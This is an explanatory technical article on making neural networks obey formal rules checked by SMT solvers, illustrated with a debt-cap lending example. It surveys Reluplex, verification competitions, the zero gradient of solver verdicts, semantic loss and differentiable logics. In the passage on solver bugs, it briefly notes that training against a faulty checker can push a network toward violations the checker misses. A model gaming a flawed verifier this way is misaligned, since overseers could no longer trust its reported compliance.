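# Training AI systems to obey formal rules when the SMT solver that checks the rules has no gradient

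## Formal rules, SMT solvers and training by gradient descent

A formal rule is a condition so exact that a computer can decide whether a given case meets it. Debt ceilings, speed limits for drones and filing deadlines can all take this form. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers are programs that decide such questions with the rigour of a mathematical proof. Neural networks, the systems behind most current AI, are trained by running them on examples and correcting them in many small numerical steps. Combining the two techniques to make a network obey a formal rule is difficult because a solver returns only a yes or a no, while training needs a numerical signal that shows in which direction, and how strongly, to change the network.

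### A rule about borrowing

Suppose a bank uses a network that takes in a firm's figures and proposes how much more the firm may borrow. The loan agreement caps the firm's total debt at 3.0 times its annual earnings. Such caps are common in corporate lending. In *FormaFin*, Hall and Eiers (2026) extracted 12,517 clauses on financial ratios from 14,526 credit agreements filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Their worked example reads "Total Debt to EBITDA of not more than 3.0 to 1.0", where EBITDA is earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation.

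Let E stand for annual earnings, D for existing debt and b for the new loan, all in millions. The rule becomes

D + b ≤ 3.0 × E

Even this short formula involves two decisions. The first is to write "not more than" as ≤ rather than <, so a firm at exactly 3.0 complies. The second is to multiply where the clause divides. Both versions give the same result for a firm with positive earnings. But if a firm lost money, its ratio of debt to earnings is negative and so below 3.0. A formula that divides would therefore pass the firm, even though lenders worry most about such borrowers.

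### What the solver returns

*The SMT-LIB Standard* (Barrett, Fontaine and Tinelli, 2026) sets the common input language for SMT solvers. It defines their basic task as deciding whether a formula is satisfiable, that is, whether anything makes it true, given a background theory that specifies what the symbols mean. In the theory of real numbers, for example, + is addition and ≤ is the usual ordering. Other theories cover whole numbers, text strings or the fixed-width numbers inside a processor.

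Z3, a widely used solver from Microsoft Research, can check the borrowing rule for one firm with E = 10, D = 22 and b ≥ 0. It returns "satisfiable" and, on request, a satisfying assignment, which is a set of values that makes everything true, perhaps b = 3. Any loan from 0 to 8 million satisfies the rule, and the solver may return whichever it finds first. A lender who wants the largest permitted loan has to ask for it. In *νZ*, Bjørner and Phan describe the extension of Z3 that maximises a quantity under constraints, which here would give b = 8.

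Two more constraints now apply: the firm needs at least 12 million for a new plant (b ≥ 12), and the bank lends no client more than 15 million at a time (b ≤ 15). The verdict changes to "unsatisfiable", because 22 + 12 is 34 and the cap is 30. The solver can then return an unsatisfiable core, which *Programming Z3* (Bjørner, 2025) describes as a subset of the tracked constraints that is enough to establish the contradiction. Here the core contains the earnings figure, the debt figure, the cap and the firm's 12 million minimum. The bank's 15 million limit is not in the core, so raising it would not resolve the conflict. A core can contain more constraints than the conflict requires, and Z3 has a setting that trims it.

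The third possible verdict, "unknown", means that the solver reached no conclusion, either because it ran out of time or memory or because its methods are incomplete for that kind of formula. It is not evidence for either of the other two verdicts.

MaxSMT is a variant for cases where the formulas cannot all hold together but a decision is still needed. In Bjørner and Phan's definition, the user supplies one formula F₀ that must hold and further formulas F₁ to Fₙ with weights w₁ to wₙ, and the solver looks for the subset of F₁ to Fₙ that can hold together with F₀ and has the largest total weight. Suppose the firm, with its 8 million of room, has three projects that cost 5, 4 and 3 million, and the bank weights them 3, 2 and 2. All three together cost too much, and so do the first two. The best choice is the first and third, which cost exactly 8 million and have a total weight of 5. The cap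 belongs in F₀ here, because if it had a weight instead, the solver would violate it whenever doing so gained more weight from the other formulas than the cap's own weight.

### Proof by refutation

An SMT solver searches for one case that satisfies a formula, but compliance means that a rule holds in every case. A rule holds in every case exactly when its negation holds in none, so the solver can prove that a rule always holds by showing that no case satisfies its negation.

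Suppose a lending policy with no network in it lends half of the remaining room, b = (3E − D) / 2, to any firm with E > 0 and D between 0 and 3E. To check whether the policy always respects the cap, the solver looks for values of E and D in that range for which D + b > 3E. Substituting the policy for b turns the inequality into D > 3E, which contradicts the range, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable". This proves that the policy respects the cap for all of the infinitely many possible firms in the range, which no amount of testing could do.

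Under a cruder policy of lending every firm 0.8 times its earnings, the same query returns "satisfiable", with a firm such as E = 10 and D = 25. This firm borrows 8 million, which brings its debt to 33 million, above the cap of 30 million. A satisfying assignment of the negated rule is called a counterexample. It is much more useful than a plain "no" because it gives the figures of a specific firm for which the policy breaks the rule.

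Reading "unsatisfiable" as a proof depends on the solver being sound, meaning that it never returns that verdict when a satisfying assignment exists. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, rely on this property to certify controllers for physical systems, and they show in miniature how the method extends to neural networks. A network is only arithmetic. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds constants, and passes the sums through a fixed curve, the activation function; the results go on to the next layer. A solver can take all of that as one long formula. Their toy network has a single input x and uses the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), an S-shaped curve, as its activation:

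g(x) = tanh(2 − 2x) − 3 tanh(1 − x) + 3/2

They ask the solver for an x ≥ 0 at which g is negative. It returns "unsatisfiable", so g is never negative in that range. The restriction to x ≥ 0 is essential because g is about −0.39 at x = −1. Edwards and colleagues note that Z3 handles polynomials, but curves like this one need other solvers, such as dReal.

### Training by gradient descent

Training adjusts a network's weights, which start out more or less arbitrary, to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The gradient lists the slope of the loss for each weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope, then recomputes the gradient and repeats, typically many thousands of times.

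Suppose a network has one weight w, initially 0.5, and proposes b = w × E. For the firm with earnings of 10 million, it proposes 5 million. In the training data, a loan officer gave this firm 9 million, so the squared-error loss is (5 − 9)² = 16. The slope of the loss with respect to w is 2 × (5 − 9) × 10 = −80, which is negative, so a slightly larger w gives a smaller loss. With a step size of 0.001, the update is w = 0.5 + 0.001 × 80 = 0.58. The proposal rises to 5.8 million and the loss falls to 10.24.

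Further steps push the proposal towards 9 million. The firm already owes 22 million, so this would bring its debt to 31 million, which breaks the cap. The loan officer broke the rule, and gradient descent reproduces the mistake because the loss doesn't include the cap. Adding the solver's verdict to the loss doesn't fix this, because almost any tiny change in w leaves the verdict the same, so its slope is zero.

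### One output, or every input in a region

People who say that they check a network with a solver may mean either of two things, and the difference in difficulty is enormous.

The modest version checks whether one particular output obeys the rule. The network has proposed 5.8 million for a firm with D = 22 and E = 10, which brings the total to 27.8. The cap is 30, so the proposal passes. This check is simple arithmetic because every figure is known. A solver becomes useful when the output consists of many linked figures, or when some figures are missing. Hall and Eiers use one to handle missing figures. They classify a borrower as compliant if the formula must hold whatever the missing figures are, in breach if it cannot hold, and "undetermined" if both remain possible. "Undetermined" differs from the solver's "unknown" because it means the solver has finished its work and the available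 figures do not settle the matter. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly checks single answers from financial AI agents. Where an authoritative formula exists, Z3 tests whether the inputs, the formula and the reported value are consistent, and the system accepts, rejects or abstains.

In the demanding version, the solver checks whether the network obeys the rule for every input in a stated region. The weights are now constants and the firm's figures are variables, and the solver looks for any E and D in the region for which D plus the network's proposal exceeds 3E. For the one-weight network at w = 0.58, if the region is every firm with positive earnings and debt up to 3 times earnings, there is a counterexample at E = 10 and D = 25, where the total is 30.8 and the limit is 30. If the region stops at debt of 2.4 times earnings, the total can never exceed 2.98 times earnings,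 so the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which proves that the network complies throughout that smaller region. A claim that a network "obeys the rule" therefore means little without a stated region.

### Four grades of assurance

The weakest grade is a *measured compliance rate*, which is how often the network's output obeys the rule on a set of test cases. Measuring it takes little compute, but the result can be badly misleading. Flinkow and Monahan (2026), in *Machine Learning with Verifiable Guarantees*, report on networks that identify the faces of a die, under the rule that a network must never predict two faces from opposite sides. One network, trained with a loss that encodes the rule, complied on 98.5% of the test cases. A verifier then tried to prove that compliance survives every small disturbance of an input. It succeeded for 51.5% of the inputs at the smallest disturbance size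 tested, and for 1.5% at the largest. Timeouts left only one or two inputs undecided in each setting, so they do not explain the gap. A network stays in this grade even if a search for counterexamples finds none, because the search may have missed one.

The second grade is *each output checked before release*. The network may propose anything, but only outputs that pass the check are released. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) proposes this arrangement for legal AI. A language model drafts the analysis, a deterministic verifier accepts or rejects each step, and only accepted steps enter the final output. In the borrowing case, the checker would block the 9 million loan and either pass the file to a person or have the network try again. The guarantee covers only the released outputs, and the system may go for long stretches without releasing any. The guarantee also depends on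 the figures that go into the check. Of the answers that Guan and colleagues' system accepted on one benchmark of financial agents, 76.7% were correct, against 56.4% for a language model acting as judge. That is a large improvement, but nearly a quarter of the accepted answers were still wrong. Their system uses a language model to extract the inputs for the check, and a misread period or unit can make everything after it wrong.

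The third is *a trained network proved compliant for all inputs in a region*. Here the solver answers "unsatisfiable" to the harder version of its question, which is whether any input in the region makes the network break a rule. The bank then doesn't need the checker for inputs in that region, but the proof doesn't cover any others. It also applies to only one set of weights, so the bank has to redo it after any retraining.

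*Compliance by construction* is the strongest grade. It means the system is designed so that no output for any permitted input can violate the formula. For example, the network can output only a fraction s between 0 and 1, with the loan set to b = s × (3E − D). Total debt then stays between D and 3E for every firm whose debt is within the cap. This holds whatever the network's weights are, at every stage of training, so no solver has to examine the network. A firm already above its cap has no compliant loan, not even a loan of zero, so the designer has to exclude such firms from the permitted inputs or decide separately how to handle them.

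All four grades are relative to the formula. If the contract counts guarantees as debt but D leaves out the firm's guarantee of a subsidiary's debts, the firm can breach the contract despite a flawless proof that D + b ≤ 3E. Such errors are hard to find by testing cases. In Hall and Eiers's benchmark, one in eight of the machine-written formulas that gave the right answer on every test case was still wrong for other figures.

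## Solvers for neural networks in 2017, and why their verdicts give no gradient

Before 2017, dedicated tools could prove properties only of neural networks with perhaps 10 to 20 hidden nodes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented an SMT solver that could handle 300 hidden nodes, enough to check prototype software for steering unmanned aircraft away from collisions. Verifiers have become much faster since then, but gradient descent could not use even an instant verdict, because the verdict would provide no gradient.

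### Reluplex

Activation functions make neural networks hard to verify. Katz and colleagues dealt with the most common one, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), written max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. The room left under a debt cap, max(0, 3E − D), has the same form. It equals 3E − D for a firm below its cap and 0 for a firm above it. Each case is linear and easy for a solver, but a solver that checks every combination of cases one by one may face 2ⁿ of them for n ReLUs, which is about 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

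Reluplex delays splitting the problem into a ReLU's two cases. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear constraints that starts with values that violate some of them and repairs the violations one at a time. Reluplex stores each ReLU as two variables, its input and its output, and temporarily allows them to be inconsistent. It splits the problem into the two cases only after the same ReLU has needed repair five times.

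Katz and colleagues show this on a network with one input x and two hidden nodes, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), whose sum is the output y. The solver must find an x between 0 and 1 for which y is at least 0.5. All values start at 0, so the solver raises y to 0.5. The hidden nodes must now add up to 0.5, so it sets the first one to 0.5. That node's value before the ReLU is still 0, so the solver raises it to 0.5 to match. This value is x, so x is now 0.5 too. The second node then receives −0.5 and correctly outputs 0. All the constraints now hold, and the solver never had to split.

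The aircraft software was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had replaced a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. One safety property was that a network never advises "clear of conflict" in certain situations with the other aircraft directly ahead. Reluplex proved it for all 42 networks tested, in about five minutes per network. A second property concerned the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks and timed out on four. The 41 proofs took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits in total. Reluplex also found a counterexample to a third property,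 which confirmed a fault already seen in simulation.

General-purpose solvers did far worse than Reluplex. Given four hours for each of eight simple queries about two of the networks, Z3 and another leading SMT solver, CVC4, solved none. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds for each.

### The reach of verifiers today

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. The benchmarks still include the ACAS Xu networks, which have about 13,000 parameters each, and the largest network is an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

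Whether verifiers can handle a network of that size also depends on the query and the architecture. A query gets easier as its region shrinks, and some of the queries about the large classifier let only a single pixel vary. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are so difficult to verify that one benchmark uses versions with only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. The leading tools have moved away from SMT solving in the strict sense. They compute limits on what each layer can output, and when those limits are too loose, they split the problem into cases.

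A much larger figure has been published for Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) write in *Vancomycert* that Marabou can handle up to 68 million nodes. Their own drug-dosing network has hidden layers of just 128 and 64 nodes, and they cite the report on the 2024 competition for the larger figure. That report, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024), gives 68 million as the number of parameters in the largest network of an image-generation benchmark that Marabou entered. "Nodes" is probably a slip, because parameters are mostly weights on the connections between nodes, and two fully connected layers of 1,000 nodes each have a million weights between them. Entering the benchmark also doesn't show that Marabou solved its largest network.

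### The slope of a verdict

Take a firm with no existing debt, so that the cap is b ≤ 3E, and the one-weight network that proposes b = w × E. With positive earnings, the proposal complies exactly when w is at most 3. If V(w) is the solver's verdict as a number, then

V(w) = 1 if w ≤ 3, and V(w) = 0 if w > 3

The slope of V at a given w is the value that (V(w + h) − V(w)) / h approaches as h shrinks towards 0. At w = 3.06, any h smaller in size than 0.06 leaves the verdict at 0, so the numerator is 0 and the slope is 0. The slope is also 0 at every other w above 3, and at every w below 3, where the verdict stays at 1. There is no slope at exactly 3, because the quotient is 0 when h is negative but −1/h when h is positive, and −1/h grows in size without limit as h shrinks.

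The verdict can be added to the loss as a penalty of λ × (1 − V(w)), where λ sets the size of the penalty for a violation. Suppose earnings are 10 million and the loan officer in the training data lent 31 million, which breaks the cap. At w = 3.06 the network proposes 30.6 million. The slope of the squared error is 2 × (30.6 − 31) × 10 = −8, and the slope of the penalty is λ × 0 = 0. With a step size of 0.001, w rises to 3.068, which worsens the violation. A λ of one billion would give the same update, because the penalty raises the loss without changing its slope.

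The verdict also omits the size of the violation. For this firm, w = 3.06 exceeds the cap by 0.6 million and w = 30 exceeds it by 270 million, but the verdict is 0 for both.

Estimating a slope by moving w a little and querying the solver again gives a result that depends on the step size and carries little information about the network. From w = 3.06, a downward step of 0.01 leads to 3.05, where the verdict is still 0, so the estimate is 0. A step of 0.1 leads to 2.96, where the verdict is 1, so the estimate is (0 − 1) / 0.1 = −10. A step of 1 gives −1. The estimate is weakest where the violation is worst. From w = 30, any step shorter than 27 gives 0, and a step of 27 gives about −0.04. The method also needs at least one extra query per weight for every update, which is infeasible for a network with millions of weights.

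A solver's verdict gives training no useful gradient because its derivative is zero almost everywhere (here, everywhere except at w = 3, where it is undefined). The difficulty is often blamed on the verdict not being differentiable, but a missing derivative at a single point does not prevent training. The ReLU has no derivative at 0, and networks full of ReLUs train well because the slope is 1 wherever the input is positive.

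Proofs about a whole region have the same flaw. The one-weight network obeys the cap for every firm with debt up to 2.4 times earnings if and only if w is at most 0.6. As w rises, the verdict stays at "proved" up to 0.6 and then drops. With more weights, the threshold becomes a boundary between weight settings that comply and those that don't, and the verdict is constant on each side.

### Why satisfying assignments jump

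A satisfying assignment contains numbers, but they can be as poor a source of slopes as a yes or no. In the earlier example, a firm had 8 million of room under its cap and three projects that cost 5, 4 and 3 million, weighted 3, 2 and 2. The best choice was the first and third. Suppose a network now estimates the room, and its estimate slips from 8 to 7.99 million. The first and third projects no longer fit, so the best choice becomes the second and third, which cost 7 million together. That remains the best choice until the estimate falls below 7 million. The selection is constant between thresholds and changes abruptly at them, so its slope is again zero or undefined.

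Continuous quantities can jump for a different reason. An ordinary SMT query may return any permitted loan. When the room for borrowing changes slightly, the solver may return the same loan because it still fits, or its search may take another path and return a very different one. Neither result measures how the permitted loans have changed. In this simple case, it helps to ask for the *largest* permitted loan, which is 3E − D and rises by 3 for each extra unit of earnings. Optimisation can therefore restore a useful slope where the quantities are continuous, but not where the solver has to choose between whole projects.

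### Difficulties that a gradient would not remove

Even with a perfect slope, verification would still be expensive in the worst case. Katz and colleagues prove that checking a ReLU network against linear constraints is NP-complete, which puts it in a class of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast on every case. Their proof turns a classic logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle consists of clauses, each of which demands that at least one of three yes-or-no statements be true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can check a clause:

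y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

If all three statements are false, y is 0; if one or more are true, y is 1. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, and the puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes the total equal n. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle. Practical networks are usually easier to verify than this, as the ACAS Xu results show, but training does not guarantee that they stay that way.

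In practice, solvers therefore run with time limits. Ladner and colleagues describe an experiment with six image classifiers that had been trained to withstand small disturbances and to make this provable. Out of 60,000 checks, 2,994 were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds each, including 14% of the checks on one network. The unfinished checks alone used about 35 days of computing time. Anyone using a solver in training would also have to decide how to score an "unknown" result. Scoring it as a violation penalises the network for the solver's limits, but scoring it as compliance is worse because it rewards weights that are hard to verify.

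Hardware adds to the delay. Training is fast because a graphics processor (GPU) applies the same arithmetic to a whole batch of examples at once. A conventional SMT solver runs on an ordinary processor, and each step of its search depends on the last, so the GPU sits idle until the solver finishes. Because the weights change at every training step, each step needs a new query. Reluplex took about 7 seconds on a typical one of the eight simple queries, so running one at each of 10,000 steps would add about 19 hours. Verifiers that compute limits layer by layer suit GPUs much better. In 2026, the top eight tools in the competition all ran on machines with a GPU.

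Rounding can also make a solver's verdict wrong. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds, because exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower. It measures the accumulated error at intervals and resets its equations if the error exceeds one millionth, but Katz and colleagues state that this does not guarantee soundness. Rounding can matter most at the limit of a rule. In standard double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3, so a firm that exactly meets a cap of 0.3 million can appear to break it. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that broke a rule only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules no longer let such a counterexample overturn another tool's proof.

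Solvers also make ordinary programming errors. In 2024 Brix and colleagues counted 403 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for Marabou, against 1,394 queries solved. In 2026 the count was 94 for NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, and 1 for the winner. These tallies overstate the danger, because they include correct answers with a faulty or missing counterexample, and because a false alarm is less harmful than a false proof. But false proofs do happen. A rival team found that, on a benchmark of transformers, Marabou relied on an outside optimiser that could report that no counterexample existed where one was expected. Training a network against a faulty checker might even push it towards violations that the checker misses, since these also earn a good verdict.

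The remedy is to have the solver supply evidence that can be checked independently. A counterexample is easy to check by running it through the network and looking at the output. An answer of "unsatisfiable" needs a certificate that a small, separate program can verify. For the firm with 22 million of debt that wants at least 12 million more under a cap of 30, the certificate is an instruction to add up the constraints, which gives the contradiction 34 ≤ 30. For networks, *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes certificates that record every split into cases, with a contradiction of this kind at the end of each branch. These certificates can be extremely large. Deleting facts that the proof never uses reduced their average size by 37% to 82%, depending on the benchmark, but made the verifier 7% to 20% slower. VNN-COMP does not yet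 require certificates, though its organisers describe this as a long-term goal.

Finally, a rule for a region covers infinitely many inputs, while a training batch contains perhaps a few hundred. A gradient computed from the batch can improve compliance for the firms in it and still leave a violation somewhere between them. A larger sample would still leave inputs unchecked. Developers had tested an earlier version of the aircraft system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues considered such testing insufficient for networks, whose inputs vary continuously.

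### What else a solver returns

Workarounds can use what the solver returns besides its verdict. A satisfying assignment can serve as a training target. If the network proposes 30.6 million under a cap of 30 million, a solver that minimises the distance to the proposal returns 30 million. The squared error against that target has a positive slope in w, 2 × (30.6 − 30) × 10 = 12, so gradient descent lowers w. A counterexample can become a training example. The network's loan of 5.8 million broke the cap for the firm with earnings of 10 million and debt of 25 million, so that firm can go into the training data with a compliant loan of 5 million. An unsatisfiable core narrows down the source of a conflict. If a network proposes loans to fifty firms and the core contains only one firm's figures, proposal and cap, changing that proposal is enough to resolve this conflict. SMTLayer, a network layer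 with a solver inside, builds its update directions from this kind of information. The verdict alone can also serve as a reward in policy-gradient training, which tries random variations of an output and makes the successful ones more likely.

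## Turning formulas into loss functions, from 2018

One workaround leaves the solver out of training. It translates the rule's formula into a function that penalizes small violations less than large ones and has a gradient. The two main kinds of translation are semantic loss and differentiable logics. Semantic loss handles rules about yes-or-no outputs and measures the probability that a network's outputs satisfy the formula. Differentiable logics also handle rules about quantities, such as the debt cap, and score how badly an output breaks them.

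### Semantic loss

Suppose the bank's network also labels each loan as "secured" or "unsecured", and exactly one label must apply. For one loan, it gives "secured" a probability of 0.8 and "unsecured" a probability of 0.3. If the two labels are independent, the chance that only "secured" applies is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the chance that only "unsecured" applies is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The outputs therefore satisfy the rule with probability 0.62, and the semantic loss is the negative natural logarithm of 0.62, about 0.48.

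Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, define the loss for a formula α and output probabilities p₁ to pₙ, up to a constant factor, as

L(α, p) = −log Σ ( Π pᵢ × Π (1 − pⱼ) )

The sum runs over every satisfying assignment of α. Within each assignment, i runs over the outputs that are true and j over those that are false. The loss is 0 when the outputs satisfy the rule with probability 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

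In the example, the slope of the loss is −0.65 for the first probability and 0.97 for the second, so gradient descent raises the 0.8 and lowers the 0.3. This moves the network towards a confident "secured", which makes the prediction worse if the loan is unsecured. The rule requires one label but does not determine which, so the correct label has to come from the data.

Two differently written formulas that mean the same thing have the same semantic loss. Xu and colleagues derive this from an axiom that a stricter formula cannot have a lower loss. They also prove that their definition is the only one, up to a constant factor, that satisfies all their axioms.

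The "exactly one" rule helped networks learn from unlabelled data, because it rewards a network for committing to an answer. With labels for only 100 images of handwritten digits, it raised a network's accuracy from 78.46% to 98.38%. Harder rules gave more mixed results. In one task, a network had to find the shortest path through a small grid with some connections removed, by answering yes or no for each connection. Trained on data alone, it got 85.91% of these answers right, but only 6.99% of its outputs formed a valid path between the required points. Semantic loss raised that share to 69.89%. In another task, a network predicted how people would rank four kinds of sushi, and semantic loss raised the share of valid rankings from 2.72% to 55.28%. Despite these large gains, about 30% of the paths and 45% of the rankings still broke rules that a short program can check.

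### Counting satisfying assignments

The sum inside the semantic loss is called a weighted model count, because logicians call a satisfying assignment a "model". A grid of 4 by 4 points has 24 connections, so it has about 17 million possible assignments, and each additional connection doubles that number. Weighted model counting is #P-hard, so in the worst case computing the semantic loss is at least as hard as deciding whether a satisfying assignment exists.

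Turning a formula into a loss function has one major advantage over querying a solver during training. The rule stays the same while the weights change, so a program can do the hard computation once, before training, by compiling the formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications that every training step reuses.

Compilation rewrites a rule so that replacing "or" with addition and "and" with multiplication gives the correct probability. The "exactly one" rule is usually written as "(first or second) and (not first or not second)". If the first has probability 0.8 and the second 0.3, the replacement gives (0.8 + 0.3) × (0.2 + 0.7) = 0.99, which is wrong. A compiler rewrites the rule as "(first and not second) or (second and not first)", which gives the correct answer, 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. The two alternatives can never both hold, so the addition counts nothing twice, and the parts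 joined by "and" share no variables, so their probabilities can be multiplied. One pass up the circuit computes the probability and one pass down computes every slope, both in time proportional to the circuit's size. For some rules, the circuit is so large that compilation never finishes.

*Learning from logical constraints with lower- and upper-bound arithmetic circuits* (Dierckx, Dubray and Nijssen, AIhub, 2026) describes a way to train with an unfinished circuit. Earlier methods used only the satisfying assignments found before time ran out, which gives a lower bound on the probability. The slope of that bound can have the wrong sign. Suppose compilation of the "exactly one" rule stops after finding only the assignment "unsecured and not secured". The lower bound is (1 − p₁) × p₂ = 0.06, and its slope in p₁ is −0.3. The slope of the true probability is +0.4, so training on the lower bound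 would reduce p₁ when it should rise.

Dierckx and her co-authors add a second circuit, built from assignments known to break the rule. If the compiler has found that "neither label" is forbidden, the probability can be at most 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) = 0.86, and the slope of this upper bound in p₁ is +0.7. In this example, the true slope lies between those of the two bounds. In general, the two circuits limit the error in the gradient and show when the approximation is too coarse to trust. The gradient can still point in the wrong direction, and loose bounds can slow training or make it unstable. The experiments adjusted the probabilities in Bayesian networks (diagrams of linked probabilities), so the method is still untested for training neural networks.

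### Measuring the distance to compliance

Semantic loss does not apply directly to the debt cap, because a loan is an amount and not a yes or no. Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, introduced a differentiable logic that handles such rules. It has three main translations:

- "a is at most b" becomes max(a − b, 0)
- "A and B" becomes the loss of A plus the loss of B
- "A or B" becomes the loss of A times the loss of B

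Suppose the loan agreement also requires interest cover (earnings divided by interest payments) of at least 2.0. A proposal would leave the firm with debt of 3.06 times earnings and interest cover of 1.9. It exceeds the debt limit by 0.06 and falls short of the interest cover minimum by 0.1. The loss is 0.06 + 0.1 = 0.16 if the proposal must meet both rules, and 0.06 × 0.1 = 0.006 if meeting either one is enough.

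DL2's loss is zero exactly when the formula holds. It adds the losses of conditions joined by "and" and multiplies those joined by "or", because a sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are, and a product is zero only if at least one of them is. DL2 has no operation for "not", so it first rewrites the formula to remove it. For example, "not (ratio at most 3)" becomes "ratio greater than 3".

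Unlike the solver's verdict, this loss has a gradient that can push a weight back towards obeying the rule. In the earlier example, the network's single weight w was 3.06, above the cap of 3, and the loan officer's figure of 31 million pushed it higher with a slope of −8. A DL2 penalty of λ × max(w − 3, 0) adds λ to the slope when w is above 3. With λ = 20 the total slope is 12, so a step of 0.001 lowers w to 3.048.

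Whether the trained network obeys the rule depends on λ. The two slopes cancel at w = 3.1 − λ/200, as long as that value is above the cap. With λ = 10, training settles at w = 3.05 and the network still breaks the rule. w reaches 3.0 only if λ is at least 20. In a real network, nobody can work out this threshold in advance. In *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023) found that the weight on the logical loss was difficult to tune and strongly affected the results.

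DL2's loss also depends on how a rule is written. The debt cap gives a violation of 0.06 when written as a ratio. The equivalent formula D + b ≤ 3E gives 0.6 if amounts are in millions of dollars and 600,000 if they are in dollars. If the debt cap contributes 600,000 to the summed loss, the interest rule would hardly affect the total.

### Which clause receives the gradient

Fuzzy logics take a different approach and give each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. They are much older than DL2, and *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) describes their algebra as the best researched of any differentiable logic. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024), in *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, score "a is at most b" as 1 − max(a − b, 0) / (|a| + |b|), which depends on the relative size of a violation and so is unaffected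 by units. The debt rule then has a truth of 0.990 and the interest rule 0.974. Logics differ in how they combine such scores:

| Translation | Both rules | Either rule | Gradient when both apply | A law that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 (a loss, so 0 is best) | 0.16 | 0.006 | Both clauses, equally | "A and A" equals A |
| Minimum, or Gödel (1 is best) | 0.974 | 0.990 | Interest clause only | "A or not A" is always true |
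| Product (1 is best) | 0.965 | 0.9997 | Both clauses | Both of these laws |

If we combine the two clauses by taking the minimum of their truth values, a smaller debt ratio doesn't raise the score while interest cover is the worse of the two. If we multiply the truth values instead, progress on either clause raises the score, a property known as shadow-lifting. But the slope for each clause equals the truth value of the other, so when both values are 0.1, both slopes are only 0.1 and learning is slow.

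A third fuzzy logic, named after Łukasiewicz, scores "A and B" as max(0, A + B − 1). Fischer and colleagues show how this fails with a rule that two numbers must both equal 1. If both start at 0.2, the score and its slope are both 0, so training leaves the numbers unchanged even though the rule is broken. A solver's verdict is useless for training because it is flat in the same way. DL2's loss for the same rule has a slope of −1 in each number, so training raises both.

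Breaking logical laws has practical effects. Stating the debt cap twice adds nothing to a contract, but it doubles the cap's DL2 loss from 0.06 to 0.12. If "and" is translated as the minimum, repetition changes nothing, but when A has a truth of 0.5, "A or not A" also has a truth of only 0.5. No translation can avoid every such problem. Varnai and Dimarogonas proved that no way of combining two real numbers has all three of these properties: the grouping of clauses makes no difference, repeating a clause makes no difference, and progress on any clause counts. Flinkow and colleagues cite this theorem without the repetition condition in their 2024 comparison, but the theorem would then be false, since addition has the other two properties.

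*Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) introduced a common language to make such differences easier to study. The user writes a rule once and then selects a translation.

### Searching a region for violations

The losses so far apply to one input at a time. To train for a rule that must hold throughout a region, Fischer and colleagues search for an input that breaks it and then train on that input. The search also uses gradient descent, but it changes the input instead of the weights.

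For example, the network that lends w = 0.58 times earnings would lend 5.8 million to a firm that earns 10 million. The firm's debt can be anywhere between 20 and 25 million. The search for a violation starts at a debt of 22 million, where debt and loan total 27.8 million, within the cap of 30 million. It minimises the DL2 loss of the *negated* rule, which starts at 2.2 million, the gap between the total and the cap. This loss has a slope of −1 with respect to debt, so the search raises the debt in steps of 1 million until it reaches 25 million, where the total of 30.8 million breaks the cap. If a step leaves the permitted range, the search moves back to the nearest permitted point, which is why the method is called projected gradient descent. Training then uses the loss of the original rule at a debt of 25 million, 25 + 10w − 30 = 0.8, and lowers w because this loss has a slope of 10 with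 respect to w.

In this example the search can hardly fail, because there is only one variable and the slope never changes. With hundreds of inputs and a deep network, the search can get stuck at a point that obeys the rule even though a violation exists elsewhere. Searching also slows training. In Fischer and colleagues' experiments, training took about ten times as long with rules that needed a search, compared with twice as long for rules that applied only to the training data.

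One rule required a network to stay confident in the correct digit when every pixel of an image could change slightly. Training raised compliance from 0% to 99.96% without reducing accuracy. For a rule that limits how fast the outputs may change, compliance on pictures of clothing rose from 0% to 98.64%, but accuracy fell from 92.79% to 81.10%.

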